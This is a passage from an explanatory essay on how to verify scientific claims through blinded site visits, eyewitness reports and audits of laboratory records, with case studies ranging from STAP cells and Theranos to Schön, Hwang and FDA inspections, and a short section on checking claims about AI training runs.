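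The decisive test was whether the cells could become part of a developing mouse. For this the team used mice whose cells all glow green, cut Obokata's clusters into pieces and injected them into 1,051 embryos of ordinary mice. They recovered 591 of these embryos, and in none of them had the injected cells made any significant contribution. After 591 clean checks, a verifier can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.5%. (This treats each embryo as an independent trial, which is generous when many received pieces from the same batch.)

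Aizawa acknowledges limits to what this proves. Teruhiko Wakayama, who had done the injections for the original papers, did not advise the team, so Aizawa could not be sure that its technique matched his. The team's glowing control embryos showed that the microscope could detect green cells, but not that the injections worked. Injecting ordinary embryonic stem cells in the same way would have tested that. Aizawa also could not rule out that conditions in the new laboratory differed from those STAP requires.

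Hitoshi Niwa, a co-author of both original papers, ran separate experiments for RIKEN. His paper *Investigation of the cellular reprogramming phenomenon* (Niwa, 2016) also concludes that the effect is not reproducible. Obokata said that she was exhausted and "extremely puzzled" (The Scientist, *STAP Author Can’t Replicate Results*). She resigned in December. A week later RIKEN dismissed the original study as flawed and said that the work could have been fabricated (Hasegawa, 2014, *Top Japan lab dismisses ground-breaking stem cell study*).

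### How to run such a visit

Before they start, the two sides should agree in writing on what counts as success. They should set the number of runs, the pass mark, and what both will conclude from each possible pattern of results, as Jonas's team did. They should also list the problems that can cancel a run, and require the claimant to raise any such problem before anyone opens the code.

The verifier should then code the samples, shuffle them and keep the key. Tossing a coin to decide what each sample contains is better than preparing equal numbers of each kind. A claimant who knows that five of ten tubes contain the substance has a 1 in 252 chance of labelling them all correctly by guessing, compared with 1 in 1,024 if a coin toss decided the contents of each tube.

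The claimant may have some reason to worry that the verifier will cheat, especially when one of the visitors is a magician. A hash commitment can protect him better than an envelope on the ceiling. Before the first run, the verifier gives him a hash of the key combined with a random string, so that he can check later that nobody changed the key.

Some runs should leave out the supposed cause of the effect, and the person taking the readings should not know which runs these are. Wood did this with the prism, and Jonas's team did it with the water signal and with silence. Where possible, the verifier should also include a run in which a similar effect is certain to occur. Otherwise, failure to see the claimed effect may only mean that the equipment wasn't working.

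Long experiments also need protection at night. Obokata's clusters took about a week to grow, during which anyone with a key to the room could have added embryonic stem cells to a dish. Restricting a claimant to certain rooms helps little if nobody controls who enters them after hours. The verifier can put numbered seals on the incubator and the door, or keep some of the samples.

Finally, the visit has to include enough trials. In a typical test, a coin toss decides which of two screens is in place, and the claimant must say which one it is. Someone guessing gets ten out of ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts. A perfect score is persuasive if one claimant takes the test once, but if a hundred people take it and all of them guess, there is a 9% chance that at least one will pass.

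Requiring ten correct answers out of ten can also be unfair. Someone who can detect the rays but is right only 80% of the time will usually fail. With more trials, the verifier can lower the pass mark to give him a better chance of passing while keeping a guesser's chance below 1%.

| Trials | Pass mark | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that someone who is right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
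| 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 38% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 50 | 35 | 0.3% | 97% |

Wood's three trials with the prism and the three coded runs in Benveniste's laboratory were too few to rule out an effect that comes and goes. If each trial takes a day, fifty may be impractical, and the verifier should then state what size of effect the test could have missed.

### Can a hostile visit spoil the work?

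Claimants often say after a failure that the visitors ruined the conditions. The argument has some merit, because some work depends on steady hands and judgement, and people do worse when watched by strangers who suspect them of cheating. A visit can also harm a laboratory's later work. In a first-person account on The Anomalist, a member of Benveniste's group says that 24 in every 200 of his team's experiments were exploratory before the visit, and only six were after it. He says the team spent the rest of its time repeating old experiments to convince other scientists.

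But pressure should also spoil the open runs, and in Benveniste's laboratory most or all of those succeeded while the same three visitors were watching. In the STAP attempt, Aizawa found no significant difference between the experiments Obokata did alone and those she did in front of witnesses. This makes the witnesses an unlikely cause of the failure, though she may not have been working at her best, since she was under heavy pressure from the press throughout.

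Jonas's test is the best evidence against the objection, because the team was not at all hostile. Ives stresses that they were trying to replicate Benveniste's results, not to disprove them, and when they failed he was still looking for an unusual explanation. The team had hired Benveniste's people as consultants and let them confirm that the machine was working before the final phase began, but the result was still negative.

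The two sides can therefore handle most complaints about conduct in the agreement. The claimant can veto a particular visitor, ask for an immunologist, or ban magic tricks. He can also do a few open runs with everyone present to confirm that conditions are good before the coded runs start. If the effect then disappears only when he doesn't know which sample is which, nerves are a poor explanation.

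Secret interventions are more awkward, because Wood could hardly have asked permission to remove the prism without ruining the test. The two sides can agree in advance that the verifier may remove or replace any part of the apparatus without saying when, except where this would damage the equipment. The claimant then has less reason to feel tricked afterwards.

### Why visits rarely confirm a claim

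If the visitors had only watched, they would have learned much less, and some would have been misled. The 1988 team would have left after seeing several successful runs. A spectator at the pilot of the recorded-signal test would have seen a large effect with impressive statistics. At Nancy, Wood could have reported only that his hosts said they could see something he couldn't.

None of these four visits confirmed the claim, partly because people seldom organise an inspection unless they already have doubts. A well-documented result that others can reproduce doesn't need one. Other laboratories had already failed to find N-rays or make STAP cells before the inspectors got involved.

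Success in a coded test is also harder to interpret than failure. Ten correct answers out of ten are unlikely to be luck, but the claimant may have noticed a scratch on one of the tubes or had help from someone who knew the code. To rule these out, the verifier would have to repeat the test with new tubes and different people, and eventually in another laboratory, which amounts to an ordinary replication.

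Wood suggested that the two sides do the experiments together. He pointed to Victor Crémieu and Harold Pender, who had worked side by side the year before because physicists doubted, wrongly, that a moving electric charge produces a magnetic field. A joint trial like theirs can confirm a claim more convincingly than a visit, because a sceptic who produces the effect himself no longer has to rely on what the claimant shows him.

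## How much an eyewitness report proves when there are no records

Wood and the visitors to Benveniste's laboratory learned most by changing the experiment. Many witnesses can't do that and see only what the claimant chooses to show them. They leave without a sample or a data file and tell other people what they saw. How far those people should believe the claim depends mainly on how easily the witness could have seen the same thing if the claim were false. This can usually happen quite easily when the claimant runs the demonstration.

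### Boyle's named witnesses

Experimenters in seventeenth-century England deliberately relied on witnesses, with some success. Around 1659 Robert Boyle had an air-pump built, largely by Robert Hooke. A piston drew the air out of a glass globe of about thirty quarts, so Boyle could watch what happened to a barometer or a mouse inside. The pump was expensive and hard to operate. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, traces only about half a dozen pumps in the decade after its invention, so most people who read about Boyle's experiments could not repeat them.

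Boyle dealt with this problem by doing important experiments in front of competent people and naming them in print, as *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) describes in detail. For the experiment he had most looked forward to, he named three mathematics professors, John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren. Hooke drew up a procedure for witnesses at the Royal Society, London's new scientific society, to sign a register of what they had seen. Boyle compared relying on several witnesses to a murder trial, where one witness isn't enough to convict but two equally credible ones usually are. Thomas Sprat, who wrote a history of the Society, added that courts decide matters of life and property on the word of two or three people, whereas the Society could offer sixty or a hundred.

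Boyle thought a witness needed knowledge of the subject and honesty, and he tried to show the same qualities in his own reports. He described his experiments at length, including leaks and failed trials, to help readers picture the scene and trust him not to hide bad results. This was sensible, but readers still had only his word that he had included all the failures.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes denied that the Society's meeting room was a public place, and he argued that the pump leaked and the globe was always full. Wallis and Wren could swear that the mercury in a barometer fell as the pump worked, but they couldn't tell by watching whether the oil and cement had made the globe airtight. More witnesses wouldn't have helped. We know Boyle was largely right about air because later experimenters built better pumps.

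### Knowledge at second hand

Scientists constantly depend on testimony, so dismissing it altogether would be unreasonable. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that if you have good reason to think an expert has good evidence for a claim, you have good reason to believe the claim yourself, even if you couldn't follow the evidence.

His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of light produces certain short-lived particles. About fifty physicists spent roughly fifty person-years collecting the data. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper, and no single person could have done the whole experiment. If a belief based on other people's word never counted as knowledge, nobody, including the physicists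 who obtained the result, would know it.

According to Hardwig, a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. He thinks an outsider may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. A claimant almost always has such a stake. Hardwig thinks bias matters less among fellow specialists, because they can test one another's arguments and will discover it.

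But others can check a report only if they have something to test. The physicists had photographs, which another group could measure again if a number looked wrong. When a visitor reports on a closed laboratory that kept no records, the only evidence is her memory of what the claimant showed her. Hardwig's argument is a good reason to trust testimony within a community that can check it, but it gives much less support to a report that nobody can check.

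### Putting a number on a report

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the amount by which a report should change someone's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(observer sees success if the claim is true) / P(observer sees success if it is false)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Prior odds are the odds a reader would give before hearing the report, and posterior odds are the odds she should give afterwards.

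Suppose a surprising claim has a prior probability of 5%. If it is true, an observer at an open demonstration has a 0.9 chance of seeing an apparent success. If it is false, she still has a 0.3 chance, because of faulty meters, wishful thinking or trickery. Her report of a success multiplies the odds by three, from 1:19 to 3:19, which raises the probability to about 14%. If she codes the samples and keeps the key, and this cuts the 0.3 to 0.01, a success multiplies the original odds by 90 and raises the probability to about 83%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure the 0.3 precisely, but the example shows why blinding can matter more than the observer's reputation.

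An open demonstration that fails is more informative than one that succeeds. With the same figures, the demonstration fails 10% of the time if the claim is true and 70% of the time if it is false, so a failure cuts the probability from 5% to less than 1%. The prior matters too. If a chip company with a good record claims a slightly faster chip, and a reader already gives the claim a 50% chance, a successful open demonstration raises that to 75%, and she can reasonably stop checking.

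So far the reader has trusted the observer completely. If the reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the observer would report a success after seeing a failure, perhaps because she misunderstood the test or the claimant paid her, then a false claim leads to a favourable report about 6% of the time, even with blinding. A favourable report now raises the reader's belief to only about 44%, instead of 83%. The observer may be justified in being much more confident than the people she tells.

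### Theranos's demonstrations

The chance that a false claim looks successful depends on what the claimant controls. Theranos, a Californian company that said it could run comprehensive blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip, controlled nearly everything in its demonstrations. When potential investors visited, someone pricked their fingers and either put the sample into one of the company's desktop-sized machines or took it away. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reports that the company often tested this blood on other manufacturers' machines. The SEC (2018), the US securities regulator, alleged that Theranos's own analyser performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on the company's published menu.

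Theranos also gave demonstrations to executives of its business partner, the pharmacy chain Walgreens, in July and August 2013, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Seven Biggest Lies Theranos Told*. The SEC alleged that Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, led pharmacy executives through a room full of newer machines, called miniLabs, that could not be used for clinical testing (described in Press Herald). The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper, reports that the company had told employees to put research machines in the same room as the clinical laboratory. Theranos never used the miniLab for patients in its clinical laboratory between its retail launch in September 2013 and the closure of its laboratories in 2016, according to the SEC complaint quoted in BioPharma Dive. A jury later convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

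A visitor who lost sight of her sample and later received plausible results learned almost nothing about the machine, because she would have received them whether or not it worked. If the probability of such results is 0.9 in both cases, the odds don't change, and a 5% belief that the machine works stays at 5%. Even an investor who sent a second sample to a hospital for comparison could have been misled, because the two sets of results would probably have agreed if Theranos had used a conventional analyser.

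Federal inspectors from CMS, the agency that oversees American medical laboratories, learned much more. They finished their visit to Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, on 20 November 2015, and CMS received further critical information in December. CMS (2016) found that the laboratory failed five major requirements and that one failure put patients in immediate jeopardy. The laboratory also had no quality-control procedure for the Edison, Theranos's own analyser, before 15 May 2014. Theranos replied that it had run quality checks before that date, and the data it submitted confirmed this, but CMS still couldn't tell how the laboratory had decided how many checks to run or which results were acceptable.

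In October 2014, 29% of Theranos's quality-control results fell outside the company's own limits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal inspection finds Theranos devices often failed its own quality tests*. Federal inspectors also picked nine samples at random from an internal study in which Theranos had tested the same blood on the Edison and on standard machines. Managed Care's *Federal Report* says the vitamin D results differed by 21% to 130%. Nine samples are too few to estimate the error rate well, but Theranos had no reason to invent figures that made it look bad.

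The inspectors also had to visit the right laboratory. Fortune (2016) notes that the company's other laboratory, in Scottsdale, Arizona, had only conventional machines and tested only blood drawn from a vein. A visitor to Scottsdale could have truthfully reported a normal laboratory and learned nothing about the Edison.

### Rossi's E-Cat

Theranos's visitors mostly didn't measure anything. Observers who do take measurements can still reach the wrong conclusion if they don't know how the device behaves when it isn't working.

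In 2011 the Italian inventor Andrea Rossi began demonstrating the E-Cat, a device he said produced heat from a nuclear reaction between nickel and hydrogen. In early demonstrations water went in and steam came out, and observers calculated the heat by assuming that all the water had boiled. Heating a kilogram of water from 20°C to boiling point takes about 335 kilojoules, and turning it into steam takes another 2,257. If only a tenth of the water boiled and the rest left the pipe as hot liquid, each kilogram would have absorbed about 560 kilojoules. An observer who assumed it was all steam would calculate about 2,590, more than four times the true amount. Anyone who hadn't measured the liquid at the time couldn't settle the question later by remembering what the steam looked like.

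In a more serious test in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2014, six researchers from Italy and Sweden ran the device for 32 days and took measurements largely with their own instruments. They reported that it gave out more than three times as much energy as it took in. They calculated the heat from thermal-camera images, which required them to know how strongly the device's ceramic surface radiates. Critics argued that the researchers had used the wrong value for this and that the correct one would remove most or all of the excess. The researchers had first run the device without fuel as a baseline, but at a much lower temperature, where such an error could go unnoticed.

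The researchers who tested Rossi's device also reported that the mix of nickel isotopes in the fuel had changed greatly, which would be excellent evidence of a nuclear reaction. But Rossi had helped load the fuel and remove the powder afterwards. The researchers could be sure what was in the powder they analysed, but not that it had been in the device for 32 days. They could have made sure of this by loading fuel from their own supplier, sealing the device and opening it themselves.

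### Project Alpha

In 1979, James McDonnell, chairman of an aircraft company, paid for a laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis to study psychic powers. James Randi, the magician who later visited Benveniste, sent its staff a list of eleven precautions and offered to help. Two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, arranged with Randi to volunteer as psychics. They deceived the researchers for more than 160 hours of experiments, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*.

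The researchers let the young men they were testing handle the objects being measured. They measured spoons before and after each session and identified them by paper labels on loops of string. The young men complained that the labels got in the way, took them off and put them back on different spoons. The measurements were accurate, but they appeared to show bending because the before and after figures came from different spoons. In another experiment, the young men had to identify pictures in stapled envelopes. They prised out the staples with their fingernails, looked at the pictures and pushed the staples back through the same holes.

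The laboratory also filmed the subjects, but they could watch the tapes. They would fail at a trick on purpose, check the tape to see what the camera had caught, and adjust their method. When one cameraman watched their hands too closely, Edwards chose him as an assistant for an experiment, and someone less alert took over the camera.

The researchers were honest, but they lacked the knowledge Boyle asked for, since physicists don't usually know sleight of hand, such as how to palm a fuse. The same tricks kept working, so 160 hours of observation did not amount to 160 separate checks. In the summer of 1981 the staff tightened the procedure on Randi's advice. AIPR's *The Project Alpha Papers* reports that they then saw no psychic effects and stopped testing the two men in 1982.

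The laboratory defended itself by saying that the early sessions were informal and that stricter tests would have followed. This is partly fair, because the stricter tests worked when they came, although The Skeptic's Dictionary says that the deception lasted four years. But anyone who had relied on the researchers' first impressions would have wrongly believed that two people were psychic.

### How much extra witnesses add

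Boyle and Sprat were right that several witnesses can be much better than one if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each witness attends a separate open demonstration, with different equipment and people in charge, and again has a 0.9 chance of reporting favourably if the claim is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. Each favourable report then multiplies the odds by three, so five raise a 5% prior probability to about 93%.

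The calculation changes if all five witnesses watch the same demonstration. Suppose that 25 percentage points of the 30% chance of a false success come from something that would fool everyone in the room, such as a rigged meter, and the other 5 come from individual misjudgement. Extra witnesses can reduce the 5 points by correcting one another's misjudgements, but they can't reduce the 25 because they all read the same meter.

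| Favourable reports | Belief if errors are independent | Belief if all depend on the claimant's equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 32% | 16% |
| 3 | 59% | 16% |
| 5 | 93% | 16% |

The last column assumes that if the effect is real, all the witnesses see it 90% of the time. Even a hundred witnesses would leave the probability that it is real at 16%. If five witnesses bring their own instruments and so cut the shared risk from 25 points to 5, they can raise that probability to about 49%. Money is therefore usually better spent on a second meter than on a second witness.

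Witnesses with the same training can miss the same things. Five physicists may all miss a trick that one magician would notice, so a report from a group with mixed backgrounds is stronger evidence than one from a group of the same size with a single background. Witnesses should also write down what they saw before they talk to each other, because otherwise one confident person's mistake can end up in everyone's report.

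### What a visitor to a training run sees

Someone who visits a data centre to check a claim about a training run is in a worse position than Theranos's investors, who at least knew whose blood was being tested. She sees racks, hears fans and watches a graph of the model's error slowly falling. A short program could draw the same graph from an old log file, and the racks would look the same if the chips were answering customers' questions instead of training a model. She would be almost as likely to see all this if the claim were false as if it were true, so the visit should barely change her opinion.

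If the run lasts 90 days, an eight-hour visit also covers only about 0.4% of it.

An inspector may learn more by questioning the staff, preferably one at a time, than by looking at a screen, because it is harder for twenty people to keep a false story consistent than for one person to fake a screen. But many engineers at an AI company, like Hardwig's physicists, each know only part of the work. Someone who wrote the software that loads the training data may honestly not know what data the company later used. An outsider has to examine the traces the computers left to find out what they did, as evaluators did when they investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026.

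### What a witness can establish alone

An observer who is present and controls the test can establish a result without a checkable record. Suppose a competent observer codes the samples herself, uses her own meter and sees the effect in all twenty trials. She then has strong evidence that the effect is real, even if the claimant has lost every notebook. Other people should believe her to the extent that they trust her honesty and skill.

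A witness can also establish physical facts when faking them would cost nearly as much as the real thing. She can report that a building exists, that it is full of racks and that the power was off when she arrived. A company could fill the racks with empty cases, so she should choose a few cases herself and open them.

An eyewitness report can be especially useful for disproving a claim. If a government says it has no data centre in a certain valley, a single inspector who walks into one there disproves the claim.

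Watching can never establish how a model got its weights, how much computing a finished run used, or what a company did while the witness was away. Witnesses at one site, however many there are, can't establish that no run took place at another. A more honest or better qualified witness wouldn't help, because she couldn't have seen any of these things either.

An eyewitness's report is more useful if she also takes away something that other people can test. In Boyle's day, a signed register at least recorded who had agreed to what. A modern observer can take half of each sample in a sealed container, and she can take a hash of the day's data before anyone knows which part of the data will be disputed.

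## Auditing the records of an experiment

An auditor usually arrives after the experiment is finished and may be unable to repeat it, so she has to judge the claim from the records the laboratory kept. She can learn the most when she can check them against evidence the claimant doesn't control.

### Working back from a reported figure

Suppose a laboratory reports that 20 rats given a new drug had an average liver enzyme level of 41 units. The auditor works back from that figure in steps.

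1. She asks for the 20 separate values and recalculates the average.
2. She picks one value herself, say 57 for rat 14, and asks for the file the measuring instrument produced. It should contain the sample number, the time, the raw signal and the calibration that turned this signal into 57.
3. She looks for the sample. If the freezer still holds some of rat 14's blood, another laboratory can measure it again.
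4. She finds the person who took the measurement, asks how he did it, and checks that he was at work that day.

If there are only 20 values, the auditor may as well trace them all. With thousands, she can trace a random sample instead. If 5% of the values are false, a sample of 59 will usually include at least one of them.

An auditor who works back from the report can check whether its results are correct, but not whether any were left out. To check for omissions, she starts with the instrument's own list of measurements and traces each one forward to the report. If the instrument measured blood from 26 rats in the week of the experiment and the report covers 20, she asks about the other six, which may belong to a different study.

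### What makes a record checkable

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, expects records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA).

A contemporaneous record is made during the work. A technician who writes up Monday's readings on Friday may misremember them, or may be influenced by knowing which readings his boss wanted. An attributable record identifies the person who made it, which is impossible if people share a password. An original record is the first recording of a measurement. A spreadsheet typed from a printout may be accurate, but it usually omits the time of the reading and the calibration.

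The FDA also requires an audit trail for electronic records. The computer must automatically log who created, changed or deleted an entry and when, and it must keep the old value. If rat 14's value changed from 57 to 47 the day after the researchers learned which rats had received the drug, the auditor can see this and ask why.

An audit trail is reliable only if the people it monitors can't switch it off. In a small laboratory, the scientist who takes the readings often also runs the computer, so he can reset the clock or delete the log. The laboratory can reduce this problem by sending a copy of each day's file, or its hash, to someone outside. (Transcripts of what an AI model did need the same protection, since they are also files that somebody can alter.)

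### Schön's deleted files

Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a series of spectacular results, including a plastic that conducted electricity without resistance. Other physicists then noticed that graphs in different papers looked alike, and in May 2002 Bell Labs set up a committee of five to investigate.

Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) explain in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that there was very little to audit. Schön had made the devices, measured them and processed the data almost entirely alone, and no co-author or colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. He had not systematically kept proper laboratory records, and he had deleted virtually all the raw data files, reportedly because his old computer was short of memory. No working devices survived, and the equipment essential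 for making them no longer gave the same results.

The committee therefore could not directly confirm or refute the physics. But electronic drafts of many papers still contained the processed data behind the graphs, so the committee could compare the curves point by point. Identical curves appeared several times in one figure on the superconducting plastic.

Real measurements don't repeat like this, because each reading includes some random error. Suppose the error can take any of ten distinguishable values, all equally likely. Two independent measurements will then have the same error at a given point one time in ten, and at 20 points in a row one time in 10²⁰. Schön conceded that the data in this figure were invalid but could not explain where they had come from. In other cases he had plotted mathematical functions as if they were measurements, which he said he did to give a more convincing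 picture of behaviour he had observed.

The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Of the other eight, two had no clear connection to a publication, and six were troubling but lacked compelling evidence. The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. They had trusted Schön much as the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example trusted one another, except that those physicists had photographs they could re-examine.

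Poor records had also protected Schön earlier. Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct* reports that managers at Bell Labs knew of some problems with his work in autumn 2001 but put them down to sloppiness. This was a reasonable guess, since plenty of honest scientists are sloppy, but the managers could have tested it by asking him to remake one of the devices with a colleague present.

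### Hwang's cell lines

In 2005 Woo Suk Hwang, a South Korean cloning researcher, claimed that his team had made eleven lines of embryonic stem cells by cloning patients' cells. The main evidence was DNA fingerprinting, in which a machine measures stretches of DNA that vary in length from person to person. A cloned line should have the same fingerprint as the patient, and the published fingerprints seemed to match.

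The University of Pittsburgh's *Summary Investigative Report on Allegations of Possible Scientific Misconduct* (2006) includes testimony from a former member of Hwang's group about how the team obtained these matches. For eight of the lines, colleagues had given him two tubes of DNA from the same source, one labelled as the patient's and the other as the cell line's. The fingerprints matched because the machine had measured the same DNA twice. Some pairs of fingerprints also had the same background noise.

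The dates were also suspicious. The witness said that contamination had ruined four of the lines and that the laboratory had thrown them away on 10 January 2005. The team started six more between February and the end of March but submitted the paper on 15 March, which the witness thought left too little time to grow and test them. Gerald Schatten, Hwang's co-author in Pittsburgh, could have seen the problem by listing the dates in order, but when he heard about the contamination in mid-January, he accepted Hwang's assurance that it was a minor nuisance.

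Investigators at Seoul National University tried to account for each of the eleven lines. The Scientist's *Hwang faked results, says panel* reports that they concluded only two existed when Hwang submitted the paper. Of the other nine, contamination had reportedly destroyed four, nobody had confirmed before then that three were stem cells, and two had no records.

The witnesses in Pittsburgh vouched for the two remaining stem cell lines, which had the most experimental support, but the investigators there decided to wait for laboratory tests. Seoul National University had three independent organisations analyse samples from Hwang's laboratory, and the analysis showed that both lines came from ordinary fertilised eggs. The witnesses may have been honest, because nobody can tell a cloned cell from any other embryonic stem cell by looking at it.

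Hwang's earlier paper, from 2004, failed in the same way. Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication* quotes the investigators' finding that none of the cells supposedly grown from that cloned line matched the donor. Critics had also suggested that Snuppy, Hwang's cloned Afghan hound, might be an identical twin of the dog he was supposedly cloned from. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korean Created No Human Stem Cells*, investigators' genetic tests of both dogs and the surrogate mother supported the cloning claim.

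### The Imanishi-Kari notebooks

Forensic tests on a notebook can be much less conclusive than tests on cells. In 1986 Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and five co-authors reported in a paper that inserting a gene into mice changed the range of antibodies they produced. A junior colleague, Margot O'Toole, found 17 notebook pages that seemed to contradict the paper. Scientists at two universities and a panel for the National Institutes of Health looked into her concerns and found errors but no misconduct.

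A congressional subcommittee then asked the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeit money, to examine the notebooks. In 1994 the federal office that handles research misconduct cases found Imanishi-Kari guilty of 19 charges, based on the Secret Service's work, a statistical analysis and scientific evidence (*ORI Finds Researcher Guilty of Misconduct*, Office of Research Integrity, 1994). The government proposed to bar her from federal research money for ten years.

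She appealed to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board, where a panel of two board members and an independent scientist held a six-week hearing and examined more than 70 original notebooks. The panel concluded in *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) that the office had not proved any of its charges.

Much of the argument was about the paper tape on which a gamma counter, the machine Imanishi-Kari used to measure radioactivity, printed its readings. Some pages of her notebook dated 1985 contained greenish tape. The Secret Service found no green tape dated after January 1984 in other researchers' notebooks. It also found that her green tapes matched much older tapes in typeface and ink, and concluded that the 1985 dates were false.

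The panel found several weaknesses in this reasoning. The examiners had seen about 60 notebooks, but only those still at MIT several years later. Students usually took theirs when they left, and many researchers copied down the numbers and threw the tape away. If other people printed five green tapes in 1985, and each had a one in five chance of surviving in a notebook the examiners saw, there is a 33% chance that the examiners saw none of them.

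Matching the ink didn't identify a particular printer either, because manufacturers might have used the same formula in hundreds of thousands of ribbons. The building manager said that printers broke down fairly often and that he replaced them without keeping a record. Two of the printers had almost identical typefaces.

The examiners also wrongly assumed that Imanishi-Kari had filled in the notebook as she went along. She kept loose tapes in folders and around her office, sometimes organised them long afterwards, and put the notebook together in 1988 after Congress demanded her data. A page she wrote in 1986 could therefore contain genuine readings from 1984. Her records were poor by ALCOA standards and made it hard for either side to prove what had happened.

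The statistical evidence had a similar problem. The data the office analysed did not appear in the paper, and the panel was not convinced that genuine data from these experiments would look random in the way the analysis assumed. One of the office's own statisticians said he would not conclude from the statistics alone that anyone had made up the data.

The Secret Service examiners accepted that no single test was conclusive but argued that the tests supported one another. The panel replied that insignificant tests don't necessarily become significant when combined. Several of these comparisons also assumed that the tapes had come from the same printer, so if that assumption was false, they could all be wrong.

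The panel acknowledged that no hearing could absolutely rule out improper conduct. But Imanishi-Kari had long offered to let investigators repeat the disputed experiments in her laboratory, and as far as the panel knew, nobody had accepted. A repeat would have helped to establish whether her results were real, though it would not have shown when she wrote a given page.

### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

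Auditors called in after an accusation can only use the records that exist. Regulators can improve the records by telling laboratories in advance what to keep. The US FDA did this after a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test, an Illinois company that tested the safety of drugs and pesticides on animals for much of American industry.

In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, became suspicious of one of the company's rat studies and asked to see the raw data. Many entries contained the abbreviation "TBD", which meant "too badly decomposed". Rats had died, and nobody had removed them in time to examine them. The final reports described orderly studies, so a reader could find the problem only in the notes on individual animals. Regulators later rejected most of the company's studies that they reviewed, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of its former officials of fraud.

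The FDA's Good Laboratory Practice rules, issued in 1978 and in effect since 1979, apply to the safety studies that companies submit to the agency. The laboratory must write a plan before it starts and put one scientist in charge of the study. Staff must enter readings promptly in ink, and date and sign them. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. A quality assurance unit inspects the work in progress and compares the final report with the raw data. Its members may not work on the study they are checking. The laboratory must also archive the records and samples. The FDA will not consider a study if the laboratory refuses to let the agency's inspectors in.

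These rules address most of the problems in the cases above, but they would not have applied to Schön, Hwang or Imanishi-Kari, who were doing basic research. They are also expensive, and requiring a signed plan for every idea a physicist wants to try out would probably be excessive.

A laboratory can also ignore the rules. The National Law Review's *At the Half* (2026) describes a foreign testing laboratory where the FDA found that staff had systematically destroyed records and backdated documents. Companies send such laboratories their products to test, so any company that relied on this laboratory's results now has reason to doubt them.

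### How the FDA inspects

When FDA inspectors visit a clinic that took part in a drug trial, they compare the data submitted to the agency with source documents, the original records such as patients' charts, laboratory printouts and signed consent forms. The inspectors also account for the drug. If the company shipped 3,000 tablets and the clinic says it gave out 2,400, the other 600 should be on the shelf or recorded as returned.

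The agency then classifies each inspection as "no action indicated" (the inspectors found nothing objectionable), "voluntary action indicated" (the firm should fix the problems itself) or "official action indicated" (there were serious violations). Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) gives the results for drug factories in India, one of the main suppliers of medicines to the United States.

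| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | 158 (56%) | 109 (51%) |
| Voluntary action indicated | 106 (37%) | 92 (43%) |
| Official action indicated | 20 (7%) | 11 (5%) |
| All inspections | 284 | 212 |

The number of serious results nearly halved, but the FDA also made a quarter fewer inspections. At the earlier rate of 7%, there would have been about 15 serious results in 2025, give or take four, so 11 could easily be due to chance. The share of clean inspections fell. These figures also don't measure how common violations are in Indian factories generally, unless the FDA picks factories at random.

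Until recently, the FDA carried out most of its surprise inspections in the United States and gave many foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). A factory could rewrite many of its records in that time. No law required the notice, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* points out.

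The FDA began a trial of surprise inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, 94 of the 114 pilot inspections in India and 16 of the 28 in China had been unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). On 6 May 2025 the agency said it would extend the practice to other countries. News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* reports that 87% of FDA audits in India were unannounced in the latest fiscal year, which ended on 31 March, up from 47% the year before.

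The 2025 announcement covers factories, not clinics that run trials. Mondaq's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil And Oversight Tools On Global Clinical Trial Data* says that the FDA's rules for foreign trials require an independent ethics committee, documented consent and an on-site inspection if the agency considers one necessary. So the agency can accept data from a clinic its inspectors have never visited. In 2026, after three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, US lawmakers asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless it had recently audited the site. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* reports that the agency promised to oversee foreign sites more closely and disclose more of what its inspectors find.

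The FDA is also trying out shorter, one-day assessments. It launched them in April 2026 and had completed about 46 by late that month, including some in its clinical research programme, according to an FDA (2026) announcement. Most found nothing wrong, and inspectors stayed longer at some sites where they saw significant problems. In a day, an inspector can check that a few charts exist, but she can't trace many figures back to their source. The agency doesn't use one-day assessments for higher-risk or more complex facilities.

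### Checking trial data against source documents

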